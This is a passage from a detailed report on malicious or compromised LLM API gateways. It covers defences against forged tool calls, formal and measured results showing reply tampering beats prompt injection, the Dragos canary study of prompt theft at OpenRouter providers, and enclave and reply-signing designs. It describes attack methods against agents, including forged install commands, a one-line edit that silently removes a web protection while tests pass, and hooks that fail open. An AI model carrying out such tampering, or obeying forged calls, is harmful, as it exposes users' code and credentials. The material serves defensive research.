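| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
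| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

Even the best reviewer missed more than a third of the crudest alterations and nearly half of the others. The agents' built-in review caught none. The reviewers and their instructions may also have differed, but the comparison suggests that a reviewer should not use the same connection as the replies it reviews.

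A company that runs its own gateway can easily give the reviewer a separate connection, but someone who buys access from a reseller because the provider does not serve their country may have no direct connection to the provider.

The last column leaves out the harmless calls that the defence let through, so it is not a false-alarm rate. The raw counts better reflect the inconvenience. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked between 74 and 82 harmless calls in 1,200 runs, or about one every 15 runs. Kimi blocked between 416 and 582, or one every two or three runs, without stopping more attacks overall than DeepSeek.

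In the table, all four reviewers stopped more calls when the explanation was missing, but being deceived by convincing explanations may not be the only reason. The allowlist ignores explanations, yet its results also varied by 13 points between levels. Something else must have differed between the runs, and it may have caused part of the reviewers' variation too. Each combination of task and malicious call also ran only once per configuration.

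The defences could not catch some attacks. An allowlist of domains and packages cannot detect a faulty line of code that names neither. The language model never reviewed calls that edited an existing file, and 49 of the 400 malicious calls did this. Even if it had judged all the others correctly, it would have stopped only about 88% of the malicious calls.

### A gate, an alarm and a log

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* takes the figures below from the full paper. The figures come from artificial test data that the researchers generated with their own programs.

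The first defence was a policy gate that blocked by default. It refused shell commands that downloaded from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package. The gate stopped all 500 ordinary injections and all 500 package substitutions, but wrongly blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands. All 10 involved an installer from a legitimate mirror site that was missing from the list.

Fu and colleagues' allowlist works on the same principle but stopped fewer than half of the attacks. The difference from Liu and colleagues' 100% is probably due to the test data. Liu and colleagues used only the two kinds of attack that the gate was built to recognise, while Fu and colleagues included malicious file changes and other actions that an allowlist does not cover. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and could keep within its rules, the attacker got past it every time.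 Liu and colleagues recommend the gate as a coarse filter for obvious attacks.

A gate also has to keep blocking tool calls if it fails. In Claude Code, a company can build a gate as a hook, a program that runs before each tool call. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code falls back on its normal permission process, so in an auto-approved session the call runs.

Anomaly screening, the second defence, scores each tool call on how unusual or risky it looks. It flagged 89.0% of ordinary injections, 50.0% of package substitutions and 50.9% of attacks that appeared only under chosen conditions. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, so an agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day would set off about 13 false alarms. When tuned to a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 43.5% of ordinary injections and almost no package substitutions. The screening is better suited to choosing which calls a person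 should examine than to blocking calls automatically.

The third was an append-only log, meaning that the client adds entries but does not change earlier ones. It stores each request and reply with the gateway's address, details of the encrypted connection and a hash of the reply. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. The log has no detection rate because it is not designed to detect attacks. After an incident, a company can use it to work out which sessions used a malicious gateway, which commands ran and which credentials to replace. But the log contains the reply as delivered, so it cannot show what the provider originally produced. It also needs protection, since it would otherwise become another store of leaked secrets.

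### Tampering after an aligned model has answered

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore malicious instructions in the material they read. Developers call a model "aligned" if it behaves as intended. *When Alignment Isn't Enough* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that even a perfectly aligned model gives no protection against a gateway that changes its replies.

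Prompt injection and tampering can be modeled as two games, in which the attacker wins if the agent performs an action that breaks its safety policy. In the prompt injection game, the attacker can change only what the model reads. The agent executes the model's own reply, *r*, so a model that never produces a harmful reply always defeats the attacker. In the tampering game, the gateway replaces *r* with *r′*, and the agent executes *r′*. The quality of the model's reply therefore has no effect on whether the attacker wins.

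A forged reply can cause a harmful action only if it follows the format that the agent expects, which is public, and the agent's tools can perform that action. The gateway can misuse any tool the agent already has, but it cannot add new ones.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack with six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle banking, travel, workplace messages and office work, tampering with replies achieved the attacker's goal in 73.5% of cases, averaged over the four areas. The best prompt injection achieved it in 17.9%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests, tampering succeeded 89.2% of the time.

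The attack fell short of 100% partly because many goals required several steps. It succeeded 39.5% of the time in AgentDojo's office tasks, which involve long chains of actions, against 93.6% for workplace messages. Success also varied somewhat by model. On Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeded 61.9% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 94% of the time with four of the other five models. This is consistent with the formal result, which concerns whether the agent executes a forged action once it arrives. An attack that takes several turns may still depend on what the real model says in between.

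A gateway can also change the request before the model sees it. On AgentDojo, this worked about as often as changing replies, in 75.9% of cases, but the agent completed the user's own task only 5.6% of the time, compared with 47.6% when the gateway changed replies. A user would be far more likely to notice such frequent failures.

Defences against prompt injection did little to help. Luo and colleagues tested several on altered code in a later version of the paper, *Rewriting the Response Path*, allowing false alarms on 5% of harmless replies. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text detected 30% of the changes in a set of programming exercises and 9% in Django, a widely used web framework. A classifier trained to recognise prompt injection detected 2% and 9% respectively. The altered code was ordinary and valid, so there was little for either defence to detect.

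CaMeL, a design that separates an agent's planned actions from the untrusted data it reads, did better at first. It reduced the attack's success rate on AgentDojo to 14.5%, although the agent completed only 37.9% of users' tasks. After the researchers adapted the attack to CaMeL, the attack's success rate rose to 50.1%.

### Why a forged call can look genuine

When a developer asks an agent to update a project's software packages, the model might reply with a command to install a particular version of one package. A malicious gateway could deliver the same command when the model had recommended a different version. The agent receives the same bytes in both cases, so a check that examines only those bytes cannot block the forged command without also blocking the genuine one.

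A stricter check could refuse both, but that would also block the agent's legitimate work. Better classifiers do not solve this problem, because a command contains no record of its origin. Evidence of origin would have to come from the provider, in a form the gateway could not forge.

Luo and colleagues give a mathematical version of this limit for the text of replies. A detector's advantage is the share of forged replies it flags minus the share of genuine replies it flags by mistake. They show that

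advantage ≤ √(*D*/2),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the forged replies differ statistically from genuine ones. If the two have the same distribution, *D* is zero, and the detector flags both equally often. Crude forgeries are easier to catch because they differ more. This fits Liu and colleagues' results for anomaly screening, which flagged most ordinary injections but only half of the package substitutions.

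The limit applies to what a client can learn from the reply itself. Luo and colleagues also tried to detect tampering from response times, because their gateway took longer when it altered a reply. After 50 turns, their detector ranked a tampered session as more suspicious than an honest one about 96% of the time. But a single forged command can do damage on the first turn, and a simple change may add little delay.

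A client can judge whether a command is dangerous without knowing who wrote it. For example, a command that sends a password file to an unknown server is dangerous whether it came from the gateway or the model. Actions such as installing a package or changing a line of code are harder to judge because they can be reasonable in one context and harmful in another.

### Limiting what a command can do

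A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, whoever wrote it. *The Cost of Proxies* notes that Claude Code can use sandboxing features built into Linux and macOS. In Codex, one setting confines file changes to the project's folder, according to *Router-Side Injection* (Vaughan, 2026). With that setting on, a forged command that tries to install a backdoor elsewhere on the machine would fail, even if the agent had accepted it as genuine.

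This works because the operating system enforces the limit, whereas Claude Code's plan mode relied on an instruction to the model.

Fu and colleagues measured whether the agent denied the call, not how much harm the call did, so their 0% result is not evidence against sandboxing. A run would have counted as a failed defence even if a sandbox had stopped a malicious command from reaching the internet.

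Narrow permissions work similarly. A GitHub token limited to proposing changes would have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, and it would also limit what a forged command could do. An agent that only needs to read a project doesn't need a tool that runs shell commands, and without that tool, no forged reply can make it run one. Vaughan also recommends requiring a person to approve actions with side effects. This adds some protection, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

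A sandbox cannot protect the work the agent is supposed to do. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with Claude Code on a small repair to Django. The gateway changed one line of the model's edit, removing a protection that stops visitors from placing hostile code in a web page. The edit stayed within the project's files, where the agent was allowed to write. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The change would do harm later, when someone put the code on a live website, so a developer would have to find it in code review.

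Sandboxing also helps against gateways that copy secrets from requests. Xie and colleagues point out that no check on delivered replies can prevent this copying. If a sandbox prevents the agent from reading the developer's SSH keys and password files, their contents never enter a request, so the gateway cannot copy them.

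## Prompts leaked beyond the gateway: the OpenRouter test of 2026

Even a trustworthy gateway has to pass each prompt in readable form to the provider, the company that runs the model. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore and his colleagues at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested what happens to prompts after that. They sent nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets and watched for anyone using the secrets. They concluded that attackers had broken into at least three providers. OpenRouter, the largest of the gateways involved, then removed three providers from its service.

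### How Dragos traced the leaks

Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) lists the planted secrets as working AWS keys to empty accounts, SSH passwords, private web addresses and the names of code repositories. They were canaries like those Liu and colleagues used on 428 gateways, but Dragos sent each one once, to a single provider. If someone later used a key, the researchers knew which prompt had contained it and which provider had received it.

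A provider may forward a prompt to another company, so the use of a secret from that prompt does not by itself identify who leaked it. The researchers narrowed the search by sending otherwise identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to use of a secret, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*.

A Reuters report published in The Standard, *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, describes the two million prompts as requests to AI providers, while some other news reports say they all went through OpenRouter. The broader description fits the findings better because the findings also cover resellers on a separate marketplace.

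### Thefts inside three providers

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

In the largest breach, an attacker stole a couple of hundred AWS keys that the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker got every request sent in those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, rather than taking it from the model's software or from stored records.

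The attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for files and passwords, and tried to add users who would keep access if the keys stopped working. There were also attempts to get access to Amazon's AI models, as there had been after the October attack on LiteLLM. In all, the stolen keys were used to make tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

Dragos lost little in these thefts because the accounts were empty. But the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attacker copied those too. This inference is strong because the attacker took every planted request in a given period, and so was evidently not singling out the planted ones.

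Dragos also thinks one attacker compromised two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both on a single rented server. But someone who had bought stolen data from two sources could have left the same trace.

### What zero data retention promises

Attackers stole requests marked for zero data retention from two of the providers. Customers use this setting to ask that nobody store their prompts or the model's replies. OpenRouter decides which endpoints are eligible for such requests, where an endpoint is a particular model at a particular provider.

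A gateway can refuse to send a marked request to a provider that stores prompts, but it cannot enforce a provider's promise not to store them, because it does not run the provider's machines. The provider needs the readable prompt to produce an answer, and OpenRouter cannot see whether the provider then logs the prompt, keeps a sample or forwards it to someone else. OpenRouter's privacy policy disclaims control over and responsibility for how models handle customers' inputs and outputs. ConductAtlas' *Disclaimer of Responsibility for Third-Party AI Provider Data Handling* counts such clauses at 290 of 352 platforms.

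Moore says that a privacy flag "only binds the first hop", according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Even at the first hop, a provider can delete requests as promised and still expose the data if an intruder copies them as they arrive. Deletion does limit what a later intruder can find, because someone who breaks in during August cannot read June's prompts if the provider has deleted them.

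### Cheap sellers who kept the prompts

Prompts also leaked without a break-in, through sellers on a marketplace for AI services. These sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on ordinary request logging and collected their customers' prompts. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand, then tested several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

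One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a gateway whose operator forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify, as well as one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Wu and colleagues had seen similar unexplained additions at five resellers.

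### The links that MiniMax opened

Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI developer opened the private links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection, the share was about two-thirds. Moore later told Reuters that the developer was MiniMax.

The links were often opened two to three days after the prompt was sent, from an internet connection in Singapore. This happened with prompts through several companies, but only when they forwarded the prompts to MiniMax's own cloud. It did not happen when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines. This is good evidence that the leak was at MiniMax and not at the resellers.

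MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links from forwarded messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had stopped doing this, had deleted the stored links and had not kept full conversations. The explanation is plausible for most of the visits, since a program can open a link without anyone reading the prompt. But Hackaday reports that MiniMax acknowledged collecting links from prompts marked for zero retention too, so by its own account it stored part of what those customers had asked it not to keep.

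The explanation does not cover everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that the person who posted it was reading a cached copy of the whole prompt. However, the full link could also have come from the addresses that MiniMax admits storing, so the incident does not prove that the person had the rest of the conversation.

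After the visits to links appeared to stop on 22 October, someone also tried to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax's models. The Standard reports that it is unclear who made these attempts or whether they obtained any code, and that MiniMax did not address the attempts or the Feishu chat in its statement.

### OpenRouter's response

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers, taken 125 endpoints off its zero-retention list and notified every customer who might be affected. It said nobody had breached its own systems, and Dragos found no evidence of a breach. But OpenRouter had helped decide where the prompts went, so customers who accepted its default routing could have their data leak from a company they had never chosen.

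According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, and these can return after passing validation. The figure is therefore not a count of leaks. OpenRouter also adopted Dragos's canary tests as a permanent check on whether providers forward or leak requests. This is an improvement on relying on a provider's written policy, although the tests can only catch a leak after it has begun.

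In a separate email, OpenRouter warned customers that someone might have read prompts sent to MiniMax, either directly or through three resellers. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names the resellers as Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake. Atlas Cloud had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore so that its customers' data would not be processed in China. The company has stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and, according to Enter.co, voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it completes security tests.

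Reports differ on whether the three providers OpenRouter removed were named. Network Security Magazine reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. Enter.co names Together AI, Phala and Novita, citing OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* lists the same three, citing BleepingComputer's article of 23 November. These names are probably right. Network Security Magazine's article has the same headline as the Hacker News story of 22 November, so it may describe what was known a day earlier. However, the names come from news accounts of OpenRouter's statement.

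### Three disclosures, three kinds of failure

All three companies published explanations, which Enter.co summarises.

| Provider | What went wrong | Requests affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a repository credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts | Requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | Samples from June and July |
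| Phala | An attacker compromised a server | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 requests arriving through OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests to MiniMax's official service | Some requests for MiniMax's models, including those from OpenRouter | 28 May to 11 November |

Deleting prompts quickly would have protected Together AI's customers, because the outsider downloaded samples that the company had stored. It would have protected Phala's customers much less, because their requests passed through a server that the attacker controlled. Novita's mistake lasted more than five months and involved no attacker. A customer might have chosen Novita to keep prompts away from MiniMax, and would not have been able to tell from an ordinary reply that MiniMax had produced it.

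The number of people affected is unknown. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 was the fourth most used model on OpenRouter in early September, with 12.4 trillion tokens in a week according to 一色, but Phala may have handled only a small part of that traffic.

These are probably not the same three providers where Dragos detected break-ins, because Novita described a misconfiguration and no intruder. Phala's dates fit the thefts of late October, and Together AI's samples come from around the time of the earliest breach, but similar dates do not prove a match. If Novita was not one of the three, at least one breached provider has not yet been publicly identified.

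### Did an enclave fail at Phala?

Phala sells confidential computing, in which software runs inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Enter.co's account does not establish whether the Phala server from which prompts were stolen was running inside an enclave, so the theft may not mean that an enclave failed. The account reports only that the attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

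If the server was outside an enclave, the case would mean that buying from a confidential computing company does not guarantee that every request gets an enclave's protection. It would not be evidence about how well enclaves work. If the server was inside one, the attacker may have got in through the software there without defeating the hardware. The software that runs the model has to read the prompt, so anyone who controls that software can read it too.

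A breach at another company, NEAR AI, was of this second kind. An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, which let them run code on one of NEAR AI's servers. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that on 8 November the attacker could have watched the server process requests, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the protected environment.

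The same attacker also got into 18 customers' agents on an older NEAR AI system and could see their chat histories, settings and logs. NEAR AI sells enclaves, but this system did not use confidential computing. There is no known connection between this breach and Phala's.

### What planted secrets cannot detect

The strength of the evidence depended on the type of secret. Someone who uses an AWS key to search an account and add users has clearly stolen it. A visit to a link may come from an automated scanner, as MiniMax says its own visits did. In that case, the visit proves only that the link left the conversation.

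As in Liu and colleagues' test, an unused secret is weak evidence that nobody stole it. A thief may also wait before trying it. One large US provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after the researchers had sent it in a single request. Passing OpenRouter's canary tests therefore does not show that a provider keeps prompts private. The thefts that Dragos found also do not show how common theft is across the industry. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

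Planted secrets also cannot detect changes to the reply. A provider or gateway could alter a tool call on its way back to the agent without using any of the secrets.

Moore advises customers to run models themselves if they can, or to deal directly with a major provider instead of accepting a gateway's default pool. He also recommends filtering out credentials before prompts leave the customer's systems, although a filter would not catch a confidential business plan.

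The usual advice not to put passwords in prompts is harder to follow with an agent, because the agent assembles most of the prompt itself. Moore warns that agents "will happily send whatever they can read, including credentials".

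## Sealing the gateway or signing the reply

Researchers have proposed two ways to reduce how much users have to trust a gateway's operator. The part of the gateway that handles readable traffic can be sealed so that the operator cannot access it, or the provider can sign its replies so that the agent can detect changes. AEGIS, a sealed gateway that Xie and colleagues presented in June 2026, works with providers' existing services. Signing requires providers to change those services, and no major provider is known to sign its tool calls.

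### What an enclave can prove

The processor isolates an enclave even from the machine's operating system. A remote user cannot inspect the enclave, so the hardware uses remote attestation to provide evidence of which program is running inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded program, called its measurement, which changes if anyone changes the program. It then uses a key that the user can trace to the manufacturer to sign a statement containing the measurement. The user checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected one.

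A dishonest operator could still misuse a genuine statement, so the statement must also contain a nonce and a hash of the certificate for the enclave's encrypted connection. The nonce is a fresh random number from the user, which stops the operator from presenting an old statement. Without the hash, the operator could show the user a real enclave's attestation while an ordinary program handled the connection.

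A whole model can run under this kind of protection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system in which the user's machine checks both the processor and the graphics chip before sending a prompt.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe, as the breach at NEAR AI illustrated. An enclave containing all of LiteLLM could pass attestation with all of LiteLLM's flaws. Xie and colleagues therefore put as little as possible in their enclave.

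### AEGIS, from source code to reply

AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Only the code that carries requests and replies is inside the enclave. The host, the ordinary machine around the enclave, stores the provider keys and handles user authentication, the choice of provider account, billing and the management pages. Xie and colleagues assume that the operator controls this host completely and may be malicious.

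The user has to decide once per version which program to accept. The operator publishes the source code, the build instructions and the resulting measurement, signs them, and records them in a public log that allows only additions. The user, or the user's coding agent, reads the code and builds it. The build is reproducible, so the same source always gives the same measurement. If the user's measurement matches the published one and the log entry is genuine, the user's machine pins that measurement and from then on accepts no other. The log makes it hard for the operator to secretly give one user a special version.

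A request then takes this route:

1. A small program on the developer's machine, the sidecar, sends the enclave a nonce and asks for an attestation.
2. The sidecar checks the hardware's signature, the pinned measurement, the nonce and the connection's certificate, and confirms that debugging is off. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
3. The agent's request travels to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave passes the caller's credential and a few labels, such as the model's name, to the host.
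4. The host decides whether to accept the caller, picks an account, and returns the provider key and the provider's name. The enclave looks up that provider's address in a list built into its own program.
5. The enclave sends the body of the request to the provider unchanged and relays the reply unchanged as it arrives. It reports only token counts, status and timing to the host.

The host can refuse a request or interrupt a reply, but it cannot make an interrupted reply look complete, because the enclave forwards the end-of-stream marker only when the provider's stream has finished.

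The host also cannot send a prompt to a server of its choice, because none of the 18 fields it exchanges with the enclave can contain a network address. Fixing the fields in this way would have prevented the LiteLLM flaw that let users redirect a request with the provider key attached, but it would not have stopped thieves from reading provider keys through an SQL injection, since AEGIS leaves those keys in the host's storage.

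### What makes a program faithful

The user relies on the program in the enclave doing nothing except relay traffic. Xie and colleagues call a program *Q* faithful if it meets three conditions:

Faithful(*Q*) = NonInt(*Q*, *L*) ∧ Verbatim(*Q*) ∧ DestPolicy(*Q*, Δ)

The first, non-interference, requires that everything the host can observe, including error messages, logs and retries, depends only on *L*, a stated list of permitted leaks. The second requires the program to relay the request and reply byte for byte. The third allows the program to send them only to destinations in the fixed list Δ.

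The researchers define confidentiality as a guessing game. The malicious host chooses two request bodies that produce the same permitted leaks, the user sends one of them at random, and the host guesses which. Its advantage is how far its chance of guessing correctly differs from one half. If the program satisfies non-interference, then

Adv(confidentiality) ≤ Adv(memory) + Adv(execution) + Adv(attestation) + Adv(client channel) + Adv(provider channel).

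Each term on the right measures how well an attacker could break one component: the enclave's memory isolation, its correct execution of the program, the attestation signature, and the encrypted connections on either side. The host can therefore do noticeably better than chance only if at least one of these components is weak. The researchers proved the bound, but they support the claim that their program satisfies non-interference only with tests and a reading of the code, and leave a full machine-checked proof to future work.

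The bound also does not cover the information in *L*. The host learns the length of the request and reply, when each part arrives, whether the exchange succeeded, how many tokens it used, and which account and provider served it. It also sees the user's gateway credential. Two real prompts usually produce replies of different lengths, so the host may be able to tell them apart by length alone.

These leaks can expose more than the topic of a conversation. Earlier research showed that an eavesdropper could work out the length of each token in a streamed reply from the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces, and then reconstruct some of the text. Xie and colleagues point out that a gateway operator is unusually well placed to do this, because every connection passes through its machine and it can generate training data with its own accounts. The enclave could pad the pieces to hide their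 sizes, and the operator could not turn the padding off, but the prototype does not include padding.

### How AEGIS performed

Xie and colleagues found that all the attacks Liu and colleagues had catalogued succeeded on an ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS. This was expected, because the attacks need readable text and the host in AEGIS has none. The tests in which the enclave withstood a misbehaving host, such as one that named an unknown provider, are more informative. A recording of the host's traffic during a live reply contained only ciphertext. The designers ran these tests themselves, and an outside team might test for weaknesses they did not consider.

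The trusted relay is 851 lines long, short enough for a user to read. To test whether a coding agent could check it for the user, the researchers planted ten faults, each breaking one of the design's rules. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Codex missed a mismatch in a destination's address and a fault that let the host control the model named in the request. A user who relied on Codex alone could have approved a relay that broke the design's rules. The researchers call this test a pilot, and a carefully disguised backdoor would probably be harder to find.

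For a small request, AEGIS added a median delay of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay outside an enclave. Sealing the gateway therefore added about 2 milliseconds to calls that typically take around a second. AEGIS's total added delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds.

All 300 test requests to OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter succeeded. But OpenRouter is itself a gateway, so on that route AEGIS hid the prompt from its own host, then sent it in readable form to another operator, who passed it to a hosting company. Sealing protects a chain of gateways only if every gateway is sealed. Xie and colleagues propose making the enclave require an attestation from the next gateway too, but they have not built this.

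A relay that changes nothing cannot mask personal data, translate between providers' formats or log prompts, which are some of the reasons companies install gateways. AEGIS is better suited to people who buy access from an operator they do not know. An operator who profits from tampering has no reason to install it, but customers could refuse to use any gateway that cannot attest that it is running a program they have checked.

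Users also have to keep checking, because each new version of the relay needs a new audit. Most changes to billing or account management don't affect the measurement. Xie and colleagues suggest that users who don't want to rebuild the program could accept a measurement signed by a key they already trust. The October attack on LiteLLM shows the risk of relying on a signature, because the project's genuine pipeline signed the malicious image. The public log would preserve evidence of such a release but might not stop anyone from installing it.

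### Earlier attested gateways

OpenGradient ran a gateway in an enclave before AEGIS. Its gateway decrypts a request, forwards it to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and signs the reply. A separate relay hides the user's IP address from the gateway, a protection AEGIS does not include. Users can check the signature in a browser on OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* page.

OpenGradient's enclave contains a complete gateway that chooses providers, handles payments and transforms traffic. Xie and colleagues object that its attestation shows that this program ran, but not that the request and reply passed through unchanged. They also object that the program is much longer than AEGIS. When they counted both systems by the same broader method, they got 10,434 lines for OpenGradient and 1,236 for AEGIS.

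The other objection is that users verify OpenGradient's gateway only after it has received the prompt. This is true of checking a reply's signature, but seems too strong for the service as a whole. According to OpenGradient's documentation, the client encrypts each request with a key from a public registry of approved enclaves, so an unapproved program should not be able to read the request. The user then relies on the registry to have checked the attestation correctly, whereas an AEGIS user checks it directly.

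Phala issues signed receipts that contain hashes of the request and reply and a record of whether the gateway verified the provider behind it. Phala warns in its instructions that an entry in the receipt is only the gateway's assertion. The client has to fetch the evidence behind the entry and check it separately, and Phala's theft in October is a reason to take that check seriously. The amount of evidence varies by provider.

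### What a provider would have to sign

The provider can digitally sign a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A gateway that changes the message cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version. Email already has a similar system, DKIM, in which the sender's domain signs a message so that servers along the way cannot alter it unnoticed.

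Suppose the model replies with a tool call that installs version 2.4 of a software package. Signing only the tool call would stop the gateway from changing the version, but would not prevent other attacks. A safer record would contain five items.

| Signed item | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the request | The gateway changes the prompt and returns a correctly signed answer to the changed version |
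| The tool call | The gateway replaces version 2.4 with one that has a known flaw |
| Name of the model | The gateway orders a cheaper model from the same provider |
| Time | Someone who reads the record later cannot tell when the model answered |
| Nonce chosen by the client | The gateway resends an old answer to an identical request |

Liu and colleagues propose a similar record. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* lists its contents as the model, the tool's name and arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a nonce, but not the request. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a more detailed design, includes the request and lets the client choose which parts of it must stay the same. A gateway can then add a tracking number, for example, without invalidating the signature. The client can also require that a field stay absent, so that the gateway cannot secretly insert an instruction where the developer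 gave none.

The client has to know in advance that a provider signs its replies. Otherwise a gateway could remove the signature and the client would accept the reply as an unsigned one. *Rewriting the Response Path*, by Luo and colleagues, presents a signing scheme called sign-c. The scheme stores the provider's public key on the developer's machine, along with a rule that replies must be signed. But a gateway operator who also supplies the client software could replace the key.

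Signing replies does not hide secrets in the request, but sign-c has an optional encryption layer that hides the request body from the gateway and leaves visible only what the gateway needs for routing, such as the model's name. That layer also needs the provider's cooperation.

### Acting before the signature arrives

If a streamed reply is signed only at the end, an agent that acts on an early tool call will run it before it can check the signature. AEGIS uses an encrypted connection that protects each piece of the reply as it arrives, which Xie and colleagues count as an advantage.

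Guan's solution is to link the pieces with hashes. In simplified form, the chain starts with a hash of the request, *c*₀, and each new piece *p*ᵢ updates it:

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *p*ᵢ)

where *H* is a hash function and *i* is the piece's position. Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes every later value of *c*. The provider signs the last value, and can also sign values along the way as checkpoints. A client that has received a valid checkpoint knows that everything up to that point is genuine, even if the connection then fails. If the provider placed a checkpoint after each tool call, the agent could verify and run that call without waiting for the rest of the reply.

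The agent's software would need to hold back every tool call until a valid signature covered it, and treat any reply without a final signature as incomplete.

### When the gateway converts the reply

An ordinary signature over a reply's bytes fails when a gateway translates the reply into another provider's format, even if the meaning stays the same. Clients that rejected every reply with a failed signature couldn't use honest gateways that translate, but ignoring the failures would let tampered replies through too.

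Sign-c avoids some of this by signing only the reason the model stopped and its tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments. It writes these in a standard form before hashing them, so the gateway can rearrange fields or change spacing without invalidating the signature. The explanation the developer reads is unsigned, so a gateway could still rewrite it to mislead someone who is deciding whether to approve an action.

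Luo and colleagues tested sign-c on new-api, a widely used open-source gateway. It rejected all 411 altered coding replies and none of 694 unaltered replies from AgentDojo. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, compared with 17.8 seconds for the model's answer. These results cover rearranged fields and spacing, but not replies that the gateway reassembled from a stream or translated between providers. Both are common in practice, so sign-c may reject some unaltered replies on a gateway like LiteLLM. The researchers ran the signing component themselves because no provider had one.

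Guan takes the other approach and makes conversion visible. The provider signs the original reply, and each gateway that changes it adds a signed receipt linking the old version to the new one. The client can verify that a named, trusted gateway made the change, but not that the change was correct, so a trusted gateway could alter a command and sign a valid receipt for it. Checkpoints cover only the provider's original stream, so a client behind a converting gateway has to wait for the whole reply before it can verify any of it.

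An attested gateway could fill this gap if it ran an audited converter and signed the result. The trusted program would then be longer than AEGIS's relay and harder to audit.

### Who signs replies today

In March 2026, Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* reported that OpenAI did not sign its replies and that Anthropic signed the model's reasoning but not its text or tool calls. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, revised in October, still said that providers had not yet shipped signed replies.

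Some smaller services do sign their replies. EigenAI signs every reply, but according to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the signature covers only a network number, the model, the prompt and the output. It doesn't cover a time or nonce, so it cannot show that an answer is new. EigenLabs joins the four items without separators, so the signature doesn't show where the prompt ends and the output begins.

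Others have prepared tools and proposed standards that a large provider could adopt. *llm_sign*, an open-source library, checks replies against the certificate that a provider already uses for its website. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a signature that binds a reply to a model and a provider. The proposal is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, which has not adopted it.

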